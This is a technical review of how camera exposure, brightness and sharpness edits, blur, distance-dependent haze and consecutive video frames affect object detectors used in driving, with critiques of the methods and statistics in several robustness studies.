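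Nine of the 13 cells are within a factor of 3.5 of each other in brightness. The other four are 2 to 6 times brighter than the brightest of the nine. Wu and Tsotsos suggest that these outliers reflect an uneven mix of camera settings in the training photographs. Chance seems a simpler explanation. Without gain, DPM reached 0.82 at 12.5 ms and 18.7 ms but not at 15.6 ms, and it is hard to see how the training data could affect only the exposure in between. One borderline detection would be enough to cause the dip. The finding that the working region shifts with the light is much more reliable than the value of any one cell.

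### Against auto-exposure

Wu and Tsotsos then used the tables to control the camera. A sensor measures the light in the room, and the system looks up the best cell for that light level and applies its settings. To reduce the influence of outliers, they first smoothed each table by averaging neighbouring cells, trying three smoothing widths. They built the tables from one part of the photographs, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over several such splits. They compared this method with the camera's own auto-exposure, which aims for a set average brightness.

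| Detector | mAP with auto-exposure | mAP with table lookup, lowest to highest of three smoothing widths |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.38 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| R-CNN | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| SPP-net | 0.63 | 0.66 to 0.69 |

The paper lists DPM, bag-of-words and R-CNN as the three detectors that improved significantly. Its figures show R-CNN doing slightly worse at every smoothing width and SPP-net doing better, so the text probably should have listed SPP-net instead of R-CNN. Neither network's change means much, because there are only 35 cases (five objects at seven light levels) and one extra detection raises recall by about 0.03. The gain for bag-of-words, 0.11 or more, is more convincing, but it comes from the same objects and simple scene as the results in the tables.

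The way auto-exposure failed is probably more useful than the averages. At 50 and 200 lux it set a long exposure and a high gain, which brightened the whole picture but overexposed the area around the object and added noise. A pedestrian in headlights on an unlit road could cause the same problem, because the pedestrian is brightly lit while most of the frame is dark.

### Does biased training data explain the sensitivity?

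Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, examined the idea that detectors fail at camera settings that were rare in their training data. They recovered the settings for just under 60% of the photographs in COCO and grouped them by exposure time and ISO, the sensitivity setting on consumer cameras, which they used in place of gain. Nearly 90% of these photographs had exposures below 1/8 of a second and an ISO of 800 or less. They then tested Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN (an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects), YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, on each group of test photographs. The scores matched the published ones in groups with many photographs but varied widely in the others, with a similar pattern for all four detectors.

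This fits the training explanation, but other causes could also produce it. About 3,000 test photographs have known settings, and only about 300 of those fall in the 60 or so sparse cells, roughly five per cell. The groups also differ in subject, since people take half-second exposures of night streets and dim interiors but rarely of daytime football matches. Tsotsos and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The agreement between the four detectors doesn't rule out these other causes, because all four were tested on the same photographs and a few unusually hard ones would lower every score.

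Their grouping is also of little use for judging driving, because all of Wu and Tsotsos's exposure times, and any that a moving car could sensibly use, fall in the first row, below 1/8 of a second. The large swings are mostly at exposures long enough to blur moving traffic into streaks.

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 tabletop scenes of everyday objects, such as cups and keyboards, under bright and dim light, using every available combination of exposure time, ISO and aperture (the size of the lens opening). They ran 16 detectors on the resulting 37,558 images. Errors rose towards both extremes of exposure, more steeply for overexposed images. Missed objects made up most of the error. Because only the light and the camera settings changed within each scene, this is good evidence that exposure itself causes the failures.

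They also compared groups of pictures that showed the same scene at the same overall exposure and looked almost identical. For some detectors, the standard deviation of the miss rate was larger than its average in nearly a fifth of these groups. Good detectors can easily cross this threshold because their average miss rate is low. If a detector misses everything in one picture out of ten and nothing in the other nine, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the group counts as unstable.

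Testing the role of training requires changing the training data while keeping the model the same. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* with an image classifier, which names the main object but draws no boxes. They displayed photographs on a screen and re-photographed them at many camera settings, with the room lights on and off. When they replaced half of the classifier's fine-tuning images with these pictures, its accuracy on new re-photographed images rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. Its accuracy on the original photographs was about 86%, so the new training data closed about a sixth of the gap. This shows that biased training data causes part of the gap. More varied data might close more of it, but cannot close all of it, because the object was no longer visible in some of the pictures.

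### What an edited file lacks

A car crosses the road at 10 metres a second, 20 metres from a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels. During a 12.5 ms exposure, the car moves 12.5 cm, or about 6 pixels in the image. If one pixel on the car collects 400 electrons in this time, the count varies by about its square root, 20 electrons or 5%, because light arrives at random. A quarter of the exposure gives 100 electrons, which vary by about 10, or 10%. The figures in the table leave out other sources of noise and are based on the assumption that the brightest clouds in the first picture reach up to four times the maximum a pixel can record.

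| Picture | Brightness | Noise | Blur on the car | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 ms, no gain | 1 | 5% | 6 pixels | white |
| 3.1 ms, gain of 4 | 1 | 10% | 1.6 pixels | white |
| 3.1 ms, no gain | 1/4 | 10% | 1.6 pixels | visible |
| First picture darkened by editing | 1/4 | 5% | 6 pixels | flat grey |

The last two pictures are equally dark, but the edited one has half the noise and four times the blur. Its sky is blank because clipping had already set all the clouds to 255, and darkening then turned every 255 into 64. A shorter exposure would have recorded the clouds. On the road, the lost detail might be a white van against a low sun. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) tested a sensor design whose pixels start again from zero when they fill up, so that software can work out the true value. The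 detector YOLOv10 did much better on the reconstructed images than on clipped ones.

Often no single exposure can capture detail in both the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. According to *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021), the brightest part of a typical outdoor scene is about a million times brighter than the darkest, while an ordinary sensor captures a brightness range of perhaps 1,000:1 to 3,000:1 in one shot. At a tunnel exit, a single exposure loses detail in either the shadows inside or the road outside.

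Robustness to edited images does not always carry over to real exposures. In the 2024 experiments by Baek and colleagues, adding aggressive digital augmentation to the training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of digitally altered photographs, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the re-photographed images from 50.4% to 49.1%. The drop is small and the task was classification rather than detection, but an engineer who had tested only on edited images would have expected an improvement. Testing on images edited to different brightness levels is still the better way to isolate the effect of brightness, because it holds noise and blur fixed. At dusk, noise and blur can change too, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a detector will work then.

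### Setting exposure to suit a detector

Later work replaces the lookup table with continuous control. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) describes a method for choosing camera settings using an image-quality score that penalises noise. With YOLOv3, the method reached an AP of 49.6 at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 44.3 for auto-exposure. Three other published methods scored between 36.3 and 43.5 in the same comparison, so replacing auto-exposure does not always improve detection.

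Onzon, Mannan and Heide trained the exposure control together with the detector, using the detector's errors to adjust the weights of both. Their control network uses brightness histograms of the current frame and some of the detector's features to predict how much to raise or lower the exposure for the next frame. To test it, they mounted two cameras side by side in a car, one with the new control and one with average-brightness control, each with a detector fine-tuned for that control. They drove through European cities, highways and tunnels in daylight, and swapped the controls between the cameras on the second day. Over 3,140 frames per camera, mAP was 32.4 with the new control and 28.8 with average-brightness control.

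The paper's main reported gain of more than 6 points comes from a simulation that made the starting exposure ten times too high or too low. With a starting error of only 1.5 times, the gain was about 3 points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. In the same mild simulation, training on the paper's own street images raised the detector with conventional control from 18.9 to 31.1 mAP. Those images differed from the earlier training data in more than exposure, but the size of the improvement suggests that a team with a poorly performing detector should retrain it on images from its own camera before redesigning the exposure control.

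Onzon's training simulated noise but not the motion blur that comes with a longer exposure. When Yan and colleagues increased the noise, exposure control of this kind lengthened the exposure to suppress it and blurred moving objects. Their own method includes blur in training, where it tries slightly different exposure times and gains and learns from whichever gives the best detections. On street images with four times the normal blur, Faster R-CNN scored 31.7 mAP with their method and 26.9 with the older control. Part of that gain comes from the different sensor their method chose. They also added the noise and blur to existing photographs by computer.

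Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a different method that needs no training: take several pictures at different settings and keep the one on which a classifier is most confident. They reported large gains over auto-exposure on photographs of printed images. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, repeated the test with 20 of the same source images. On the original benchmark's pictures, the method scored 49% and auto-exposure scored 28%. On new pictures from four set-ups of their own, auto-exposure scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than the method in all four.

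One possible reason is that the original camera set its exposure for the white page around each small print, which left the print too dark. If so, much of the reported gain came from comparison with a poorly exposed baseline. Wu and Tsotsos's results may have the same problem, because they left the auto-exposure's target brightness and measuring area at their defaults. Yuan and colleagues also found that the best setting for each picture, chosen using the correct answer, beat auto-exposure by 8 to 25 points in their four set-ups. Better exposure control could therefore still help, although some of that margin is luck from picking the best of 27 attempts afterwards.

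Another option is to combine several exposures into one picture. Many car cameras already do this, usually in a way designed to look good to people. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the exposures to suit the detector. This can keep both the tunnel wall and the road outside visible, but a moving car is in a slightly different place in each exposure, so the detector has to handle the mismatch.

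## Brightness and sharpness sweeps on street images

As part of a wider study of camera faults, Ceccarelli and Secci edited finished street images rather than changing a camera's exposure. They listed the ways a vehicle's camera can fail, wrote code to imitate the effects, and ran six detectors on 480 to 500 KITTI images at 130 settings. These settings included ten brightness factors from 0 to 15 and six sharpness factors from −5 to 0.

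Of the six detectors, FastBox, SqueezeDet, the more powerful SqueezeDet+ and a SqueezeDet variant built on the ResNet50 network use a single camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a stereo pair (two cameras side by side) and also estimate each car's 3D position. SSD and Faster R-CNN are not among the six. The scores cover only cars. On clean images, FastBox had an AP of 87%, the ResNet50 detector 88% and SqueezeDet+ 89%. Disp R-CNN reached 58% on the harder task of placing 3D boxes.

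### Where the brightness settings lie

Large brightness changes cut AP drastically for all six detectors, and Ceccarelli and Secci found none clearly more robust than the others. The brightness settings closest to the clean image are 0.6 and 1.5, so the results show only roughly where each detector's AP starts to fall. A detector that starts to fail at 0.95 could look the same as one that starts to fail at 0.65.

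The next table shows how far apart the settings are. Its last column gives the change in light that would produce a similar picture, assuming pixel values follow the usual display curve, which is roughly light raised to the power 1/2.2. Real cameras use different curves, so the figures are only a guide.

| Factor | Pixel values that turn white | Equivalent change in light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none below 255 | 1/14 |
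| 0.6 | none below 255 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 170 and above | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 85 and above | 11 times |
| 4.5 | 57 and above | 27 times |
| 7.5 | 34 and above | 84 times |
| 15 | 17 and above | 390 times |

A working auto-exposure system would correct most of a 27-fold change, so settings of 4.5 and above represent a broken camera. Ceccarelli and Secci wanted to imitate such a failure, which they attribute to a stuck shutter or iris. A range up to 15 is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves only four settings, from 0.3 to 3, for ordinary changes in daylight.

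In the stereo tests, Ceccarelli and Secci altered the image from only one of the two cameras. DSGN and Disp R-CNN estimate depth by matching the left image to the right one, so a bright left image beside a normal right image disturbs the matching as well as the detection. The effect on matching can be large. When one camera had mild chromatic aberration, a lens defect that shifts the colours slightly against each other, Disp R-CNN still scored about 80% for 2D boxes but only 2% for 3D boxes. At dusk both images would darken together, so the stereo brightness curves are poor evidence about the effects of weather, though they are good evidence about the effects of a fault in one camera.

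Ceccarelli and Secci also looked for an effect of training. FastBox was the only detector trained with random changes of brightness and contrast, and it handled the brightness settings slightly better than the other three single-camera detectors. Under the same mild chromatic aberration, however, it scored 23% while the other three scored between 42% and 56%. Since FastBox was not more robust in general, its training is a more plausible explanation for its advantage in brightness. But the evidence is a small advantage in one detector with its own architecture, and Ceccarelli and Secci call their analysis insufficient.

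### What a negative sharpness factor does

The detectors seem to tolerate changes in sharpness much better. At the most extreme factor, −5, FastBox and SqueezeDet still had an AP of at least 70%, as did DSGN and Disp R-CNN for ordinary boxes. Blur was far more damaging. When each pixel was replaced by the average of a 10 × 10 square, no detector scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars.

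The explanation probably lies in Pillow's sharpness formula, which blends each pixel *x* with its smoothed value *s*. At a factor of −5 it becomes

*x′* = 6*s* − 5*x*

The fine detail is the difference between the original and the smoothed copy, so the formula reverses that detail and makes it five times stronger. Pillow's documentation gives examples only for factors of 0, 1 and 2, but sets no limit on the value. Haeberli and Voorhies explain that negative factors invert the image when the formula adjusts contrast, and the same arithmetic inverts the detail for sharpness.

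In Debian's copy of the library's filter definitions, *ImageFilter.py*, the smoothing filter gives the central pixel a weight of 5/13 and each of its eight neighbours 1/13. These weights are enough to calculate the filter's effect at a vertical edge between pixel values of 60 and 120.

| Sharpness factor | Pixel row across the edge |
|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 60, 60, 120, 120 |
| 0 | 60, 74, 106, 120 |
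| −1.17 | 60, 90, 90, 120 |
| −5 | 60, 143, 37, 120 |

The edge gets softer as the sharpness factor falls to about −1.2. Below that, a bright fringe appears on its dark side and a dark fringe on its light side, and both grow as the factor falls further. Only the first part of the sweep therefore reduces sharpness in the ordinary sense. A comment in Secci and Ceccarelli's code repository *Python Image Failures* (2020) describes the image at −3.5 as blurred and very close to their blur fault. The image may look blurred from a distance, but its fine detail is inverted.

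Changing the sharpness barely affects broad shapes. For vertical stripes that repeat every *P* pixels, the smoothing filter multiplies the contrast by *h* = (7 + 6 cos(360°/*P*))/13, and a sharpness factor *f* multiplies it by *h* + *f*(1 − *h*). The table compares this effect with that of the 10 × 10 blur, ignoring clipping. A value of 1 means unchanged contrast, 0 means the stripes have vanished, and a negative value means dark and light have swapped places.

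| Stripes repeat every | Factor 0 | Factor −1 | Factor −5 | 10 × 10 blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.08 | −0.85 | −4.54 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.54 | 0.08 | −1.77 | 0.14 |
| 8 pixels | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| 16 pixels | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

At −5, patterns 16 pixels wide keep 79% of their contrast, compared with 47% under the blur. A nearby car in a KITTI image is often at least 100 pixels wide, so its outline, windows and wheels mostly survive the sharpness change. A distant car 20 pixels wide would lose much more. The result at −5 therefore shows that some detectors tolerate strong fringes on fine detail, but not that they tolerate poor focus.

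The negative factors also probably don't correspond to any fault. Ceccarelli and Secci wanted to imitate an ISP that skips its sharpening step. This would produce a slightly soft image, like applying a factor between 0 and 1 to the sharpened image, but their sweep has no setting between those values. A tester who wants stronger blur than a factor of 0 gives should use a wider smoothing filter, as their blur sweep does. That sweep has 25 levels, from 1 × 1 to 25 × 25 pixels. The first level is the clean image, because averaging over a single pixel changes nothing.

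### The same faults in a driving simulator

Ceccarelli and Secci then put some of the faults into the camera of a simulated car and ran it 2,700 times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving program, developed by another group, uses a 384 × 160 pixel camera image and the car's speed to predict five points along the path ahead. A controller turns these points into steering, throttle and braking. The program outputs no boxes, so the experiment cannot link individual crashes to specific missed objects.

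The experiment had 2,700 drives, 150 with the clean camera and 150 with each of 17 faults. Each set of 150 had 50 drives along a straight road, 50 with one turn, and 50 on longer routes through a town with 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A drive failed if the car hit something or ran out of time. *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Secci and Ceccarelli, 2020), an earlier conference version, used 31 faults and 4,800 drives. Both versions report the same collision counts for clean images, so the 2,700 drives are probably a subset of the 4,800. The repository gives the percentage of successful drives in the larger set.

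| Camera image | Longer routes | One turn | Straight road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Brightness 1.5 | 76 | 96 | 98 |
| Brightness 2.5 | 18 | 48 | 78 |
| All white | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All black | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Sharpness −3.5 | 80 | 86 | 100 |
| Blur | 6 | 40 | 82 |

Even a blind car completed 12% of the straight drives, because it rolled forward and happened to meet nothing, so success on the straight road is weak evidence that the program could see. On the longer routes, which are a better test, a brightness factor of 1.5 lowered successes from 45 to 38 out of 50, a difference that could partly be luck. Some real harm is likely at 1.5, since successes over all three kinds of route fell from 145 to 135 out of 150, and the harm is clear at 2.5.

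The driving program's success rate on the longer routes fell from 76% to 18% between 1.5 and 2.5. The KITTI sweep goes straight from 1.5 to 3. If the six detectors lose accuracy as abruptly as the driving program did, that sweep skipped most of the range where their accuracy falls.

A factor of 2.5 caused many more collisions at sunny noon than in wet, cloudy weather or heavy rain. Secci and Ceccarelli attribute this to the darker images in bad weather, which can be brightened more before they clip. Because the severity of a given factor can vary between photographs, a sweep over a mixed set of images should report results separately for dark and bright originals, or at least record how many pixels inside the labelled boxes turn white at each step.

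Sharpness −3.5, like most of the other faults, did more harm on turns than on straight roads. Most collisions happened while the car was turning, and the program could generally still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. Perhaps it needed finer detail to plan a curve than to detect a large car in front of it. The small image may have added to the effect. It is about a third as wide as a KITTI image, so a three-pixel filter covers a larger part of the scene.

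Some failed drives were not dangerous. In these, the car stopped for another vehicle and did not move again before time ran out, which counts as a failure. The failure rate is therefore higher than the crash rate.

### Brightness in even steps

dpEmu, a Python library for damaging data in controlled ways, comes with a sweep that avoids the uneven spacing. dpemu's *Object detection* reports the mAP of four detectors on COCO's 5,000 validation images at eight evenly spaced levels of added brightness. The strength runs from 0, the clean image, to 1.4, and is not a Pillow factor. The figures use an IoU requirement of 0.5.

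| Strength | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| 0.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 0.4 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 47.1 |
| 0.6 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| 0.8 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| 1.0 | 39.5 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| 1.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| 1.4 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 22.8 | 25.5 |

Faster R-CNN lost 6.9 points at the first step, 2.7 at the third and 9.3 at the last. The large loss at the last step fits the expectation that clipping erases more and more edges. The early loss is unexpected if the detector's filters ignore a constant added to every pixel. One possible reason is that the library instead moves pixels towards white, as its parameters, a target and a ratio, suggest. This would lower the contrast from the first step.

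YOLOv3 started 8.2 points behind Faster R-CNN and finished 3.1 points ahead. It kept 46% of its clean score, while Faster R-CNN kept 35% and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector like YOLOv3, kept 38%. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are the better pair for judging the effect of the number of stages, since both come from the same collection of trained models and use the same underlying network, a 101-layer ResNeXt. Their curves fall almost in parallel. YOLOv3 has a different network, and dpEmu's developers trained it themselves, so its advantage more likely comes from the network or the training than from having one stage.

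The sweep tests only brightening, and most COCO photographs do not show streets. The results also include no counts of missed objects or false positives, so they cannot show which kind of error increased.

### Recording the first failure

A sweep can also record the strength at which each image first causes an error. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the strength of an edit from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output differed from its output on the clean image. A detector's score is the average of this strength over 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and a detector that never fails scores 100%. Besides brightening and darkening, they tested fog, rain, snow, shadow and sun flare.

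| Detector | Brightening | Darkening | Mean of all seven edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 98.8 | 71.9 |
| YOLOv11s | 25.0 | 90.5 | 43.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 24.0 | 88.5 | 43.0 |

A fourth model, labeled Detectron2, averaged 39.6%. Detectron2 is a software library with several detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN, so it is hard to tell which architecture produced this score.

The result need not contradict dpEmu, where Faster R-CNN lost accuracy from the first step and YOLOv3 held up better, because the two studies measured different things. dpEmu's mAP counts every labelled object, including small and faint ones, while Pettersen and Zhu considered only the object the detector recognised best in each image. Faster R-CNN would therefore still score 100% if it recognised a large car in the foreground after strong brightening but missed every distant pedestrian.

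The same choice may have made the YOLO detectors look fragile. Suppose a detector finds two cars, with confidences of 0.91 and 0.90. If slight brightening changes these to 0.90 and 0.91, the best-recognised object is now the other car, and the method counts a failure although the detector found both. This might explain why the YOLO detectors failed at an average strength of about 25% even though average confidence hardly changed over most of the brightening range. Checking the individual images would show whether it does. The method also compares each output with the detector's own output on the clean image, not with labels, so it counts no error when a detector calls a van a bus at every strength.

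Using the average first failure as a safe limit is risky, because many images can fail well before it. Pettersen and Zhu take Faster R-CNN's average of 70% in fog as the point above which relying on the detector becomes dangerous. But the average would also be 70% if half the images failed at 40% and the other half at 100%. The spread between images was wide, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points in two cases.

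A second experiment tested detectors that a student racing team had trained to find cones beside a track. The original model, based on YOLOv5s, scored 86.7% under brightening. Versions trained further on edited images scored 100%. The same edits produced both the training and test images, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those edits. Under snow, all the retrained versions did worse than the original.

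The original cone detector's score is perhaps more informative than the gain. The detector has the same architecture as the YOLOv5s that scored 24.0% on the street images, and differs only in its training on cones and its test images. If those two differences can change the score by more than 60 points, the 75-point gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11s is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

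### Choosing the range and the steps

The range of a sweep can decide which detector looks best. In dpEmu's results, Faster R-CNN would rank above YOLOv3 at every level in a test that stopped at a strength of 1.0, but below it in a test that used only 1.2 and 1.4. A tester should therefore publish the whole curve and choose the range from the intended use. For a car that drives from noon to dusk, the tester could set the range by comparing the brightness of frames that the car's own camera recorded on the same street at different hours. Pettersen and Zhu point out that the strength of artificial fog means little until somebody has matched it to visibility in metres. Image-quality metrics offer another scale for measuring strength.

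Brightness and contrast factors multiply pixel differences, so steps of equal ratio make more sense than steps of equal size. Raising the brightness factor from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the picture's brightness, but raising it from 10 to 15 increases brightness by only half. The factors 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.71, 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83 rise by a ratio of about 1.4 at each step and cover the range of most ordinary changes.

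Small steps take more computing time. dpEmu's eight levels took 6 hours and 16 minutes for four detectors, so the 41 levels needed for steps of 2.5% would take about 32 hours. It is faster to run a coarse sweep first and add levels where the curve is steep, such as between the factors of 1.5 and 2.5 in the CARLA drives. If the goal is only to find the first failure in one image, a binary search could halve the interval each time and finish in about six runs of the detector instead of as many as 40. This works only if a detector that has failed at one strength also fails at every greater strength. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors behave this way. A small shift in confidence can make an object vanish at one level, and another could well bring it back at the next.

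These choices have not yet produced a full comparison of SSD with Faster R-CNN. Ceccarelli and Secci, dpEmu's developers, and Pettersen and Zhu did not test SSD or vary contrast alone. Borji ran both detectors on the same blurred images, but at only one blur strength, so his results cannot show whether SSD starts to fail earlier or fails more gradually than Faster R-CNN.

A direct sweep would take little compute. It could use the brightness factors above, contrast factors from 1 down to about 0.2, and smoothing filters of increasing width in place of negative sharpness factors. At each level, it should count missed objects and false positives separately for small and large objects, using a confidence threshold fixed on clean images. If SSD and Faster R-CNN differ by no more than RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN did in dpEmu's sweep, the choice between SSD and Faster R-CNN should depend on their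 accuracy and speed on clean images.

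## Detectors that fail under changes people barely notice

A sweep's curve can stay almost flat at low strengths while the detector loses particular people whom a viewer still sees easily. To find these losses, a tester has to compare the detector's results for each person in the clean and changed images. In tests at Carnegie Mellon University, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) ran several person detectors on images with common changes such as blur, and with haze and defocus computed using stereo images. They reported the results in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*. In some cases, a barely perceptible change ruined detection. The group later published a longer journal article on the subject, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021).

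### The price of keeping one person detected

With a fixed confidence threshold, the detector either finds a person or misses them. Pezzementi and colleagues used a finer measure, the number of false positives per image that a user must accept to keep detecting that person. The tester sets the threshold at the confidence the detector gives the person, then counts the false positives in the test set that pass it. The figures below are invented examples for a detector that processes ten images a second.

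| Threshold | False alarms per image | At ten images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | one every 100 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | one every 10 seconds |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | one a second |
| 0.1 | 1 | ten a second |
| 0.03 | 10 | a hundred a second |

If blur lowers a detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.1, the detection threshold has to drop to 0.1 to keep that pedestrian, which raises false alarms from 0.001 to 1 per image. The detector still outputs a box on the pedestrian, but a car that braked for every box with at least that confidence would brake for false alarms so often that it would hardly move.

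Philip Koopman, a co-author of the study, posted examples from it in *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018). In these examples, moderate blur or haze made a person three to five orders of magnitude harder to detect. The detector was MS-CNN, a two-stage detector that proposes regions from several feature maps instead of one.

The team chose these images because they showed the largest changes for MS-CNN. They show that one person's detection can collapse under a moderate change, but not how often this happens. A "moderate" change may also be stronger than the "barely perceptible" changes that Pezzementi and colleagues mention in their summary.

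The measure exaggerates small changes when the clean confidence is very high. Suppose that in 10,000 images one false alarm scores above 0.95 and ten score above 0.90. If the detector's confidence in a person drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the measure rises tenfold, though any sensible threshold would still accept the detection. A thousandfold rise is harder to dismiss, because even from a single false alarm in 10,000 images it leads to one in every ten images, or one a second in the example above.

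Averaging false alarm rates over many people can also mislead. If 99 people stay at 0.001 false alarms per image and one rises to 100, the mean increases a thousandfold, from 0.001 to about 1, while the median stays the same. A tester should report the whole distribution, or at least the share of people whose false alarm rate rises more than tenfold.

The false alarms should come from the clean images, for the same reason that a sweep needs a threshold fixed on clean images. Using false alarms from darkened images would hide a uniform fall in confidence.

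### Haze and defocus that depend on distance

Blurring a whole photograph equally, or lowering its contrast equally, ignores how far away things are. Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. The usual formula for it is

*x′* = *t* · *x* + (1 − *t*) · *A*, with *t* = e^(−*βd*)

where *A* is the brightness of the haze itself, *d* is the distance to the object and *β* is the density of the haze. For objects at the same distance, this is a contrast reduction with factor *t*, plus a constant. With *β* = 0.01 per metre, *t* is 0.90 at 10 metres and 0.37 at 100 metres. A step of 60 between a dark coat and a lighter road shrinks to 54 for a pedestrian 10 metres away and to 22 for one 100 metres away. A uniform contrast reduction has to be wrong for at least one of them.

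Defocus depends on distance too. The width of the blur is roughly

*c* = *F* · *D* · |1/*d* − 1/*d*₀|

where *F* is the focal length in pixels, *D* is the diameter of the lens opening and *d*₀ is the distance at which the camera is in focus. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an opening of 5 millimetres and a lens that has slipped to focus at 2 metres. The blur is 1.5 pixels wide for an object 5 metres away and 2.4 pixels wide at 50 metres, where the object is also a tenth of the size in the image.

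To apply either formula, a tester needs the distance at every pixel. Pezzementi and colleagues used stereo image data, in which distance can be estimated from how far an object shifts between the left and right pictures. Nearby objects shift more, and the estimate becomes less accurate with distance. With cameras half a metre apart and the same focal length, a shift of 10 pixels means 50 metres and a shift of 11 pixels means about 45 metres, so a one-pixel error noticeably changes the haze on a distant pedestrian.

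Most labelled photographs have no matching stereo image. Pezzementi and colleagues found that in some cases they could predict a detector's robustness to the distance-based changes without stereo data, so simple edits may sometimes be enough for a first check.

### The same street a thirtieth of a second later

Consecutive video frames differ in small ways that occur naturally. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows two frames of a street scene, taken 0.03 seconds apart, with four people in each. Mask R-CNN misses a woman in the first frame, then detects her in the second but misses a man it had detected before. It detects three of the four people both times, so counting correct detections does not reveal the change.

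An earlier study with the same lead author, *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, only counted objects. In one example, YOLO's count of people at a café varied between zero, one and two over several seconds, though one person was there throughout. Counts show some of the instability, but they miss swaps like the one in the street scene.

Tung and colleagues therefore used videos from the MOT Challenge, a benchmark for tracking, in which annotators give each person the same identity number in every frame. For two adjacent frames, the consistency score is

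*C* = (*n* − *lost* − *gained*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of labelled objects present in both frames, *lost* is how many of them the detector finds only in the first frame, and *gained* is how many it finds only in the second. If two people appear in both frames and the detector finds both in the first but only one in the second, the score is (2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. A video's score is the average over all adjacent pairs. The detector has to give an object a confidence of at least 0.7 for it to count as found.

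Tung and colleagues ran pretrained versions of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on 11 videos. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, and the two-stage detectors were more consistent and more accurate than the one-stage ones. At 30 frames a second, the average person appears in or vanishes from the detector's output about once a second at 97.1% consistency and about five times a second at 83.2%.

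However, the misses are probably far from random. If a detector found each person with the same probability *p* in every frame, independently of the previous frame, the expected consistency would be 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 that is 68%, well below the lowest measured score. To reach 83.2% with random misses, the detector would have to find about 91% of the people. A detector that finds fewer must be missing many of the same people frame after frame, and the flickering must be concentrated in others whose confidence is close to the threshold.

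The more dangerous failure can also get the higher score. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for ten frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian only in the fifth frame, its output changes in two of the nine pairs of consecutive frames, and it scores 78%. If it misses the pedestrian in the fifth frame and all later ones, its output changes once, and it scores 89%. A detector that never finds anybody scores 100%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on small in-vehicle computers, gives the same warning about its own consistency measure, which tracks whether a sign keeps its label. That measure also leaves out tracks shorter than five frames, which could include some of the signs that flicker most.

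Software can fill short gaps in detection. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps an object that was recently detected with high confidence in its output for up to two missed detector frames by predicting where it has moved. This would cover the pedestrian missed once but not the one missed for six frames. Without such a rule, a single miss can remove an object from the output for several frames, because some trackers delete the object and then wait for repeated detections before reporting it again.

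### Why objects vanish between similar frames

Motion blur and people passing behind each other are visible causes of fluctuating detection counts, but other causes are harder to see. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes a test with a camera pointed at motionless 3D models. Flickering fluorescent light changed the number of detections by a statistically significant amount, but the counts still fluctuated after the experimenters removed the flicker, the video compression and all motion. Sensor noise and the camera's automatic adjustments are the obvious remaining candidates.

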